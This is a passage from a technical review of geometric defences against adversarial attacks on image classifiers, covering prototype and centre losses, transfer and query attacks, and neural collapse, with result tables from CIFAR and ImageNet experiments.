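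| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsive prototypes | 92.0 | 51.3 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.2 | 45.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, early stopping | 86.1 | 56.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Repulsive prototypes | 71.7 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
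| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 59.8 | 22.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, early stopping | 52.7 | 28.1 | – |

Serban and colleagues could not reproduce the 28.1% published for the method in the last row. When they tested the network its developers had released, it scored 20.8%, about the same as repulsive prototypes, but its clean accuracy was more than 17 points lower.

If these figures were true robust accuracies, the method would compare well with adversarial training. It loses less than two points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training loses six or more. It also needs one forward and backward pass per batch, compared with eleven for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 127 epochs, slightly more than the 100 used for the best adversarially trained networks.

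Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by another three percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the attack had not quite converged there, and by half a point on CIFAR-100. Earlier defences had also been stable as the number of steps increased. The Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy under PGD barely changed between 50 and 200 steps, but it later fell below half a per cent when the attack's objective changed.

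### Output dimension and overfitting

To choose the size of the output space, Serban and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 50, 100 and 200 output dimensions.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after 50 and 100 epochs of training, with PGD taking 20 steps.

| Output dimensions | PGD, 50 epochs | PGD, 100 epochs | Clean, 50 epochs | Clean, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.2 | – | 90.3 | – |
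| 100 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 200 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 89.5 | 91.1 |

They conclude that the output dimension affects robustness but barely affects clean accuracy. Angular separation cannot explain the effect, because nine dimensions are already enough to separate ten prototypes as widely as possible. The pattern also changes with training length. After 50 epochs, 200 dimensions did slightly better than 100 dimensions, but after 100 epochs they did ten points worse. The table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs, so some of this may be chance.

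Serban and colleagues attribute the drop at 200 dimensions to overfitting. During training, clean accuracy stayed level while accuracy under PGD declined, seemingly sooner than in adversarial training. They suggest that large weight updates can push images towards a decision boundary, so they used early stopping and a learning rate ten times smaller than usual.

This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the geometric argument. If compact, well-separated classes produced the robustness, longer training on the same loss should preserve or improve it, because the training images should move closer to their prototypes while the prototypes stay fixed. Overfitting could partly explain the behaviour, since the clusters may tighten for training images but not for test images. In that case, however, one might expect clean test accuracy to suffer too.

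Serban and colleagues stopped training early but do not mention a separate validation set or say how they chose the stopping point. The epoch with the highest accuracy under a particular attack may be one where that attack happens to work badly, even if the network is no more robust to other attacks. This matters less for adversarially trained networks, because their accuracy under stronger attacks tends to be within a few points of their accuracy under PGD.

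### What the attack maximised

The paper uses the same letter for the loss in its PGD formula and the prototype loss, so the attack presumably maximised the prototype loss for the correct class. If so, it had the same flaw that weakened Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack on the Max-Mahalanobis centres, because the loss rises whenever the output moves away from its own prototype, even in directions that lead to no other class.

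This can be misleading, as the cosine version of the loss shows. Suppose ten prototypes have the ideal spacing of 96° and an output starts exactly at its own class's prototype.

- On the direct path to a wrong prototype, the prediction flips at the halfway point, about 48°. The cosine to the correct prototype is 2/3 there, so the loss is (1 − 2/3)², or 0.11.
- In a direction at right angles to all ten prototypes, the output can turn by 80° and still be classified correctly. Its loss is then (1 − 0.17)², or about 0.68.

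An attack that maximised this loss would select the second move, even though it accomplishes nothing. In a 100-dimensional output space, ten prototypes span at most ten dimensions and leave at least ninety for such moves. Training pulls the outputs towards the prototypes, so it is unknown how far an attacker could move a real network's outputs in those directions. But wasted moves may be one reason why adding output dimensions raised the measured robustness at first, although the added dimensions allow no extra separation.

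An attacker can remedy this by taking each of the nine wrong prototypes in turn and raising the output's cosine similarity to it. Tramèr and colleagues had already done the same with distances to the Max-Mahalanobis centres in 2020. AutoAttack would also work with the similarities to the ten prototypes as logits. Serban and colleagues report neither test, although they cite Tramèr and colleagues' paper and write that none of the related defences had proved effective.

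### A claim nobody has tested

Serban and colleagues give several reasons to trust their results. Their method adds no randomness and does not transform the input, so they did not expect it to obscure gradients. Transferred examples also did less damage than white-box ones. But the Max-Mahalanobis defence was also deterministic, and its gradients still vanished.

Serban and colleagues also compared the mistakes of their CIFAR-10 network with those of an adversarially trained one. For six of the ten classes, the most common wrong answer under attack was the same for both networks, and the two shared over 65% of their misclassified adversarial examples. They infer that some images are more sensitive than others regardless of how the network is trained. The overlap is modest evidence that the two networks are robust in similar ways, because they misclassify about 49% and 44% of the attacked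 images, so nearly half of one network's errors would also occur in the other even if their errors were unrelated.

The paper presents the behaviour at larger budgets as a further strength. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the CIFAR-10 network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy and still classified over 30% of the images correctly. The CIFAR-100 network kept more than half of its robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster. But the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy had also declined more slowly than that of an adversarially trained network, and stronger attacks later showed that it had almost no robustness, so a slow decline is as much a warning sign as a strength. The curves stop at 16/255, well below a budget at which every classifier has to fail.

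No later independent test of repulsive prototypes seems to have been published. Serban's thesis repeats the method and the headline results a year later, just after a chapter which concludes that all defences so far had been broken. So nobody has refuted the 51.3% figure or confirmed it under an attack that could have exposed a failure. AutoAttack's record is still the standard reference for prototype defences; *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites how often the attack lowered published figures. Given what happened to the closely related Max-Mahalanobis loss, that figure would most likely drop a lot too.

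### Training one layer at a time

Ordinary training computes the loss at the output and sends its gradient back through all the layers. Ren and colleagues instead train each hidden layer on a loss of its own. They call the method geometry-aware learning and are interested in it partly because brains may learn in a similarly local way. Their network is fully connected, with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and ten outputs. Training proceeds as follows:

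1. Attach a linear classifier with random, frozen weights to the first hidden layer.
2. Train only that hidden layer for ten epochs on the local loss, then freeze it.
3. Do the same for the second hidden layer, using the first layer's outputs as inputs, and then for the third.
4. Train a final linear classifier on the features of the last hidden layer.

The local loss is

β · (cross-entropy of the random classifier) + | D_between / D_within − α |

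where D_between measures the squared distances between features of different classes, D_within does so for features of the same class, and β weights the two parts. The first part makes the features useful for classification. The second part pulls the ratio of the distances towards a target α, chosen separately for each layer. In one MNIST experiment the three targets were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62.

The printed definitions sum the distances over all pairs, but the targets make sense only for averages, which the text also mentions. In a balanced sample of ten classes, pairs from different classes outnumber pairs from the same class by about nine to one, and the ratio of their summed distances can never fall below nine. Minimising the loss would then push this ratio as low as possible and draw the class means together.

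With averages, the lowest possible ratio is 1, which means that all class means coincide. A pair from different classes has the usual spread within classes plus the distance between the two class means, so

α = 1 + (mean squared distance between class means) / (mean squared distance within a class)

This makes the target modest. At α = 1.05, the squared distance between class means is 5% of the squared distance between two images of the same class. At α = 2.62 it is 162%, but a typical feature is still slightly further from its own class mean than that mean is from the midpoint between it and another class mean. The classes can still be easy to separate, because in 1,000 dimensions most of the spread may be in directions that do not lead towards another class. But Mustafa and colleagues' margin argument does not apply, because it requires small balls with wide gaps between them.

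The ratio has two advantages over the prototype conformity loss. Multiplying all features by ten leaves it unchanged, and training no longer optimizes it once it reaches the target. Like the other losses, though, it uses only clean images.

### Tests with one-step attacks and random noise

Ren and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on a simplified CIFAR-10, with images converted to greyscale and reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They report clean accuracy similar to that of ordinary training. Their main robustness experiments use FGSM and Gaussian noise. They plot accuracy against perturbation size, averaged over ten runs, but give no table of robust accuracies. In these plots, classifiers attached to deeper hidden layers lose accuracy more slowly, and the whole network does better than an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

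The curves are hard to compare with other results. Pixels run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 is only 0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The grey CIFAR-10 images also have 784 input values instead of 3,072. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that, for weights of the same average size, an attack on a quarter as many inputs has about a quarter of the effect.

The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. Tolerance to random noise reveals little about the worst perturbation of the same size, and the prototype conformity network also did well against FGSM before AutoAttack removed almost all its accuracy. The deeper layers' advantage may come from more stable features, or from the extra nonlinear layers making the gradient at the original image a poorer guide to the loss a full step away. Testing with PGD would help to distinguish these explanations.

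Ren and colleagues support their interpretation with an energy model borrowed from the Hopfield network, a classical model of memory. Features that resemble the stored pattern of a class have low energy, and the energies of two digits, 0 and 2, overlap less in deeper layers. This analysis describes how clean images cluster and does not involve any attacked images.

Ren and colleagues also argue that the trained features form a smooth surface. For each layer, they rank the directions in feature space by how much the features vary along them and measure how quickly the variance falls with rank n. In the visual cortex of mice, the variance falls roughly as n^(−γ), and an exponent γ above about 1 indicates a smooth code. They find two regimes in each of the three layers, with exponents of 0.94, 1.32 and 0.38 for the first regime and 3.57, 2.38 and 2.11 for the second. They interpret the steeper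 second regime as evidence of a smooth, differentiable representation that resists gentle attacks.

Differentiability does not support that conclusion, because a differentiable function can still be extremely steep. A network built from linear maps, layer normalisation and tanh units is differentiable practically everywhere, however it was trained. Robustness depends on how steep the feature map is near each image, and the variances of clean features do not measure that.

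Accuracy was also mapped across values of α and β. In deeper layers, the map for FGSM came to resemble the map for clean images, so the settings that helped against the attack were largely those that helped without it. It is therefore unclear whether the distance ratio improves robustness beyond making the classifier more accurate. The evidence is weaker than for repulsive prototypes, which were at least tested against 100 steps of PGD, even though a stronger attack on a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units would take little compute.

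## Transfer and query attacks on these defences

To support their robustness figures, Mustafa et al. and Serban et al. both argue that their defences do not mask gradients, because attacks without access to the defended network's gradients did less damage than attacks that used them. Pang et al. make a similar argument from query attacks. Later white-box attacks on two of these three defences show that this argument fails.

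### What a transfer test measures

The score in a transfer test is the share of the source network's adversarial examples that the target still classifies correctly. It depends on how vulnerable the target is, but also on how well the source's perturbations suit it.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example separates the two. A perturbation of size ε that follows the signs of the target's own n weights changes its score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. Suppose the source's signs agree with the target's on a fraction q of the inputs, regardless of how large the weights are. The change is then

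εmn · (2q − 1)

When 60% of the gradient signs agree, the transferred perturbation has only a fifth of the effect it would have if they all agreed. A defence can therefore score well against transfer attacks by making the network less sensitive, or merely by giving it different gradient signs from the source model's. In the second case, an attacker who knows the right signs can fool the network as easily as before.

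### Transfer results for the prototype defences

The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under transferred PGD examples. The first five rows come from Mustafa and colleagues (ε = 0.03) and the last two from Serban and colleagues (ε = 8/255, 20 steps). VGG-19 is a convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet.

| Target | Source | Clean | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-110 | Ordinary VGG-19 | 90.8 | 29.1 |
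| Prototype conformity | Ordinary VGG-19 | 90.5 | 76.4 |
| Prototype conformity, trained with PGD examples | Ordinary VGG-19 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| Prototype conformity, trained with PGD examples | Adversarially trained VGG-19 | 91.9 | 72.5 |
| Prototype conformity, trained with PGD examples | Mądry and colleagues' network | 91.9 | 71.7 |
| Repulsive prototypes | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 72.5 |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 86.1 | 75.1 |

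The prototype network's accuracy under transfer attack varies by 17 points depending on the source model. Mustafa and colleagues used the ordinary VGG-19, the weakest of their three sources, for their main black-box results, and concluded from the network's 88.8% accuracy that such attacks have negligible potential against it. Attacks from the adversarially trained VGG-19 reduced accuracy far more, although that model's own accuracy fell to zero under white-box PGD.

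Absolute accuracy figures from different transfer tests are hard to compare. In this experiment, adversarial examples made on the ordinary VGG-19 reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 52.7%. In its developers' tests, the network kept 64.2% accuracy against examples made on an independently trained copy of itself, although those examples should transfer better.

Transferred examples lowered the repulsive network's accuracy further from its clean level than they did the adversarially trained network's. Serban and colleagues nevertheless read the two results as similar, and as a sign that repulsive prototypes behave like adversarial training. Accuracy fell by 19.5 points for the repulsive network and 11 for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, the repulsive network fell from 71.7% to 36.2%, losing about half its accuracy, while the adversarially trained one fell from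 54.1% to 37.4%, losing less than a third.

Pang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis networks, using PGD and the momentum attack. They tested only the untargeted versions because targeted examples usually transfer poorly. They present these results as a chart, and their numerical results for black-box attacks come from SPSA.

### SPSA and the number of queries

SPSA estimates a gradient by querying the network around the current image. It draws random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1, moves a short distance δ in both directions along each, and averages

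v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ

over the batch. The attacker then uses this average in place of the true gradient.

The gradient estimate improves with batch size. If the loss is roughly linear over the distance δ and each of the n items in the batch is a separate random direction, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where d is the number of input values. The next table compares this cosine for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, with the accuracy that Pang and colleagues measured for the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss at ε = 8/255.

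| Attack | Cosine with the true gradient | Accuracy, untargeted (%) | Accuracy, targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA, batch of 128 | 0.20 | 57 | 69 |
| SPSA, batch of 4,096 | 0.76 | 41 | 52 |
| SPSA, batch of 8,192 | 0.85 | 37 | 49 |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps | 1 | 36.0 | 48.7 |

Pang and colleagues observed that SPSA's results approach those of PGD as the batch grows, and took this as verification that the robustness is reliable and not caused by gradient masking. But both attacks optimised the same objective, the distance from the correct centre or to one wrong centre. With enough queries, SPSA becomes PGD on that objective and has the same faults. Their agreement shows that the computed gradient is the objective's true gradient, but not that following it is a good way to change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted every wrong centre in turn, which reduced accuracy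 to less than half a per cent.

In the same paper's CIFAR-100 results, untargeted SPSA with a batch of only 128 reduced the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy to 15.8%, while untargeted PGD reduced it to 23.4% after 10 steps and 21.9% after 50. The attack using a noisy estimate of the gradient was therefore stronger than the one using the exact gradient, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Pang and colleagues do not comment on this. The same reversal appears for all five losses in the comparison, including ordinary softmax (1.9% under SPSA and 8.0% under PGD), so it probably has more to do with the PGD attack than with the centre loss.

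### Square Attack

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient, so it avoids the vanishing softmax gradient that protected the Max-Mahalanobis network. Croce and Hein ran it once, with 5,000 queries per image. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, under Square Attack, a white-box attack on the cross-entropy, and the full AutoAttack ensemble.

| Network | Square | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
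|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 35.82 | 89.48 | 0.00 |
| Prototype conformity | 33.91 | 8.16 | 0.28 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 53.10 | 44.75 | 44.04 |

The query attack did much better than the cross-entropy attack against the Max-Mahalanobis network, which correctly points to gradient masking. The cross-entropy attack did better against both the prototype conformity network and the adversarially trained network. This comparison alone would therefore flag neither, although the prototype conformity network has a robust accuracy of at most 0.28% and the adversarially trained network has about 44%.

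Square can miss most adversarial examples. In the same evaluation, at ε = 0.02, it left 88.55% accuracy on one version of an earlier defence by Pang and others, an ensemble trained to give diverse predictions, while the cross-entropy attack left 0.18%. More queries can help. On another defence, whose activation function makes its output discontinuous, Croce and Hein doubled the query limit and added ten restarts, and accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% (the second figure is from 500 images). A larger query budget might well have lowered the 35.82% and 33.91% further.

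### Why weaker black-box attacks prove little

Let r be a network's true robust accuracy, w its accuracy under some white-box attack and b its accuracy under some black-box attack, all at the same budget. Any attack can miss adversarial examples but cannot invent them, so

w ≥ r and b ≥ r

If a model's accuracy is lower under a black-box attack than under a white-box attack, the white-box attack has certainly missed some adversarial examples. If it is higher, the black-box attack has missed more than the white-box attack, but we can't tell from this how many the white-box attack missed. Both accuracies can be far above the model's true robust accuracy.

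The prototype conformity loss without adversarial training is such a case. Transferred PGD left 76.4% accuracy, white-box PGD left 27.2%, and AutoAttack left 0.28% on what was probably the same kind of network. Mustafa and colleagues assume that a network without gradient masking should do better against black-box attacks than against white-box ones, and they conclude from seeing this pattern that their network has no masking. This doesn't follow, because a network with masking shows the same pattern whenever the black-box attack is weak enough.

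The argument is weaker because there is reason to doubt that the black-box attacks in these papers were strong. The transfer attacks used source models trained with other losses, so the examples may have followed directions that did not carry over to the target. The first two rows of the transfer table show a possible sign of this. The source, the examples and the target architecture are the same, but the ordinary ResNet-110 keeps 29.1% accuracy and the prototype version keeps 76.4%. Some of that gap may be a real reduction in sensitivity, but AutoAttack's result indicates that any such reduction is small at this perturbation budget. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects a mismatch between source and target.

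Correctly finding no gradient masking in a network doesn't show that the network is robust. An ordinary softmax network usually has usable gradients, and PGD uses them to fool it on nearly every image.

### Matching the source to the target

Recent transfer studies support the suspicion about mismatched sources, although they vary architecture, data and adversarial training rather than prototype or margin losses. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends heavily on how the source and target are related, and warns that a low success rate may come from an incompatible pairing, not a robust target. The study trained each detector configuration only once, so its results don't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

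In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations aimed at one ResNet fooled it on 2,336 images. Other ResNets also misclassified 82% to 91% of those images, but the attack was weaker against other architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained source models produce stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones. At a large budget of ε = 16, these attacks reduced other adversarially trained networks to 13.16% accuracy on average. This fits the prototype conformity results, where attacks from both adversarially trained sources were much more effective than those from the ordinary VGG-19.

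A fair transfer test of a geometric defence would include a source model with the same architecture and loss as the target, trained from a different random initialisation. Serban and colleagues matched the architecture, reasoning that different building blocks make transfer less predictable, but trained their source model with softmax cross-entropy. For a loss with fixed centres, the source model should also use the same centre for each class as the target. An attacker can easily do this for the Max-Mahalanobis loss, because its centres come from a published procedure.

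The transfer result also depends on the attack used on the source. A second Max-Mahalanobis network would have the same saturated softmax as the first, so PGD on its cross-entropy would produce weak examples that fail on both. The evaluator should first check that the attack succeeds on the source, and could use one that pulls the features towards each wrong centre. Adding ordinary and adversarially trained sources, and counting an image as robust only if no source's example fools the target, would further tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, but would not make it exact.

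### An attacker who copies the defence's answers

An attacker who doesn't know the training loss can still train a source model to copy the target's decisions. Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and Nguyen (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences this way. Only one, Verma and Swami's error-correcting codes, belongs to the geometric family, and it was tested in its 32-bit version with four networks. The others include image compression, random transformations and a detector of adversarial inputs.

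The attacker holds some share of the training images and may ask the defence for its predicted label, but sees no probabilities. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Discard the original labels and label the images by querying the defence.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the synthetic model, on these labels.
3. Use the synthetic model's gradient to make a shifted copy of every image, add the copies to the set, and query the defence for their labels.
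4. Train again on the larger set, for four rounds of training in all.
5. Run white-box attacks on the synthetic model and send the results to the defence.

The attacker's set of images doubles between rounds. An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs labels for 400,000 images by the last round, and one who starts with 1% of them needs 4,000. Because the attack uses only the predicted label, the saturated functions in the code-word decoder do not hinder it.

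Mahmood and colleagues report their results as differences from an undefended network. The table converts their results for the untargeted momentum attack, the strongest against undefended networks, into percentage accuracies. These accuracies seem to count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, since some are higher than the network's accuracy on clean images.

| Attacker's share of the training images | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, code words | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, code words |
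|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 | 93.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| 25% | 59.7 | 41.4 | 13.5 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 28.1 | 10.7 | 19.8 |
| 75% | 39.2 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 25.9 | 22.9 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| 100%, original labels, no queries | 38.4 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 43.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the code-word network's accuracy ranges from 93.3% to 22.9% as the attacker gets more data and so a better source model, while the defence stays the same. Against an attacker with 1% of the data, the network looks almost invulnerable and is 14 points more accurate than the undefended network. It is less accurate than the undefended network against every stronger attacker who can query it.

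Differences in architecture may explain part of that deficit. The undefended network was a ResNet-56, while the code-word networks were simpler convolutional ones, which may have been closer to the synthetic model and easier for it to approximate. On Fashion-MNIST, the code words gave a small improvement, averaging 6.8 points across the five attackers who could query the defence.

An attacker with all the CIFAR-10 images reduced the code-word network's accuracy to 38.1% without queries and 22.9% with them, a difference of about 15 points. The difference for the undefended network was about 12 points, so most of the benefit of querying was not specific to the code words. The querying attacker also trained on eight times as many images, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the extra data from that of the labels obtained through queries.

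## Neural collapse and the limits of clean class geometry

Ordinary training can produce much of the geometry that the prototype and centre losses try to impose. If an image classifier keeps training long after it classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards a point and the class means spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It offers a test of the geometric defences, because networks that show it would be robust if compact, well-separated classes were enough for robustness.

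### The four properties of collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained three standard types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They minimised plain cross-entropy for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where the training error reached zero. The loss can still fall after that point, because the network can keep raising the probability of the correct class. During this terminal phase, four properties emerged together. With K classes, and with each class mean measured from the mean of all features, they are:

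1. The variation within each class vanishes. The measure is tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance of features around their own class mean, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, and falls towards zero.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart. The relative variation in their lengths falls towards zero, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(K−1).
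3. The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means. The measure is the squared distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling each set to the same total length.
4. The network's prediction agrees with the nearest class mean. The measure is the share of test images on which the two disagree.

The second property describes the same simplex that Pang and colleagues built into the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. The measures of the first three properties don't depend on the overall scale of the features, so a network can't improve them just by moving all the features further apart, as it can with the prototype conformity loss.

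### Why collapse might help

Papyan and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a benefit. The first, from linear algebra, is that a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others can turn small noise into large errors. With the simplex arrangement, the last layer's matrix equally stretches all the directions that distinguish the classes, which gives that layer some protection.

The second reason is a theorem about feature vectors that equal their class mean plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where no class mean is longer than 1. For small σ, the error rate of the best linear classifier shrinks roughly like exp(−β/σ²), and the simplex gives the largest possible β, K/(4(K−1)). With ten classes, β is 0.278 for the simplex and 0.25 for class means at right angles, so most of the protection comes from having distinct means at all.

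Both arguments begin at the features, and neither limits how much the feature map amplifies a change to the input.

Papyan and colleagues also tested robustness by attacking 100 test images with DeepFool for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and they divided the perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252, or about 2.5% of the image's length. The mean rise was 0.2452, almost ten times as large, so a few combinations must account for most of it.

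This is evidence that DeepFool needed larger perturbations after longer training, but neural collapse may not be the cause. The test also did not measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so the perturbations could have grown and still been tiny. *3D-ANC* (2025) still applies the idea, imposing equal angles between class centres to protect classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, but *CCAR* (2026) argues that robustness needs a different arrangement, in which classes use separate blocks of features.

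### Features that leap between clusters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked collapsed networks. They trained a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three runs of each. On the CIFAR datasets they used ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 128/255 in ℓ2. Their main measurements are on training images. Collapse is much weaker on test images, so a failure there could simply mean that the images had never been inside the clusters.

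PGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks to 0%. The collapse also disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class. The class means no longer formed a simplex, and the features no longer clustered around them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters, even though it has about the same ℓ2 norm as the largest perturbation the ℓ∞ attacker could make. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size, which also suggests why the theorem about Gaussian noise implies little about attacks.

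However, when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by predicted class instead, the mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, so the features were not scattered at random. They describe the angle between the two means as small, citing 11.4° for comparison with the 96.4° between different clean classes. The features had moved from one cluster to near another, which they call "cluster leaping".

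An untargeted attack distributes images unevenly among the wrong classes, which distorts the collapse measures. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a targeted attack that pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on in a circle. The attack succeeded on every image. The angles between the means of the attacked groups were again nearly equal, and the means lined up with the weights of their target classes, but their lengths varied and the features within each group remained spread out.

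The margin condition of Mustafa and colleagues requires λ, the distance that an attack can move the features, to be less than half the gap m between classes. An attack that moves a feature to another class mean violates this condition, because the feature crosses the whole gap and λ is therefore about as large as m. Making the clusters tighter would hardly help, since the problem is how far the attack moves the features rather than how wide the clusters are.

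### The same clean features with different robustness

Experiments on trained networks leave open whether a better version of the same clean geometry might be safe. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) rules this out with a small construction in which robustness changes while the clean features stay exactly the same.

The inputs are points (u, v) in the unit square. Two points of class A have u = 0.25, and two of class B have u = 0.75. The first feature is about 0.98 · (2 − 4u), and the classifier predicts A when it is positive. The decision boundary is at u = 0.5, which is 0.25 away from every data point. A modified version of the feature has a narrow triangular spike just to the right of each class, pointing down beside A and up beside B. Each spike starts at the data points, where its height is zero.

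| Position of a class A point | First feature without spikes | First feature with spikes |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.25 (clean) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| u = 0.26 (attacked) | 0.94 | −1.02 |
| Prediction under attack | A | B |

The two classifiers have identical features, logits and losses on all the clean points, but a change of 0.01 fools the second one everywhere. Narrower spikes can make the required change arbitrarily small, and a network with standard ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, can compute these spikes exactly. Therefore, no measurement on clean features alone can guarantee a minimum level of robustness. Such measurements do not capture the steepness of the feature map between the data points, which here rises from about 4 to 200.

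The construction doesn't show that trained networks contain such spikes, but Alqithami also tested trained networks. *CÆNL* concerns active learning, in which the network's outputs help determine which images people label next. It adds a loss that penalises the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter at two depths of a ResNet-50. The features are first scaled to length 1, so enlarging them can't reduce this loss. Training used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and no adversarial examples. The next table compares three versions that selected the images with the least certain predictions for labelling. Each row averages six training runs, and the attack is AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on all 5,000 validation images.

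| Scatter penalty | Within-class ÷ between-class scatter | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 71.5 | 0.010 |
| Fixed weight | 2.7 | 72.3 | 0.000 |
| Weight adjusted during training | 1.6 | 73.4 | 0.003 |

The penalty cut the scatter ratio by 60% and improved clean accuracy by almost two points, but robust accuracy stayed near zero. In all twelve versions Alqithami attacked, no network classified more than one of the 5,000 attacked images correctly.

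These classes were still far from full collapse, so the result is weaker evidence about perfect clusters than the attacks on collapsed networks are. The attack budget was also large enough that it could have hidden a small gain, although an earlier geometric loss showed no overall advantage at smaller budgets in a pilot. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), an ordinary ResNet-18 detected adversarial examples with 82.8% accuracy, matching a network trained to cluster its features more tightly.

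### Whether robust networks need collapse

Compact clean clusters could still be necessary for robustness without being sufficient. Testing this requires examining networks that resist attacks. Su and colleagues trained the same architectures adversarially until the networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked.

These networks also collapsed, on both clean and attacked images. The clean and attacked features each formed a simplex, and by the end of training the two were effectively the same, as the angle between corresponding class means had fallen almost to zero. Choosing the nearest class mean therefore gave a robust classifier on the training images. The attacked features remained more spread out around their class means than the clean ones. Training with smaller budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 produced results between those of ordinary and full adversarial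 training.

If every robust network looked like this, one might suspect that collapse was necessary. TRADES provides a counterexample. Ordinary adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked images. TRADES adds two terms:

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · KL(prediction on the clean image, prediction on the attacked image)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and Su and colleagues set its weight β to 6. The second term penalises only differences between the predictions and does not specify where the features lie.

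Both terms of the TRADES loss approached zero on the training images, but the features did not collapse. The measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times as large as under adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex even long after the training error reached zero. Yet in the CIFAR-10 results that Serban and colleagues collected, TRADES withstood PGD about as well as adversarial training with early stopping.

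Full neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, but class separation still matters. An accurate classifier has to keep the clean features of different classes on different sides of its decision boundaries, and a robust one has to do the same for attacked features. Networks trained with TRADES can do this without tight clusters or evenly spaced classes.

Collapse on attacked training images did not reliably indicate robustness on new images either. The adversarially trained networks correctly classified all their attacked training images but fewer than 40% of the attacked test images. The features of those test images did not form a simplex. Late in training, test accuracy under attack rose a little while the class means moved further from the simplex, the opposite of what would happen if robustness simply increased with collapse.

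### Where the clusters break

Su and colleagues also tracked the features through the hidden layers of the CIFAR networks. On clean images, the clusters become tighter from layer to layer. In the early layers of an ordinarily trained network, attacked images are as tightly clustered as clean ones, and the two are hard to tell apart. The attacked features separate from their class only in the later layers.

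The full network misclassified all the attacked CIFAR-10 images, but a classifier that picks the nearest class mean in an early layer labelled about 40% of them correctly, in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was lower in the early layers of an adversarially trained network, but the attacks were made separately for each network, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The 40% is also not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because PGD targeted the output of the whole network. For the early-layer classifier, these images were closer to a transfer attack, and an attack on the early-layer distances would probably lower its accuracy further. The experiment tells us more about where the damage happens. A perturbation that hardly moves the early features moves the last ones from one cluster to another, so the later layers must amplify it.

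### Measuring the features under attack

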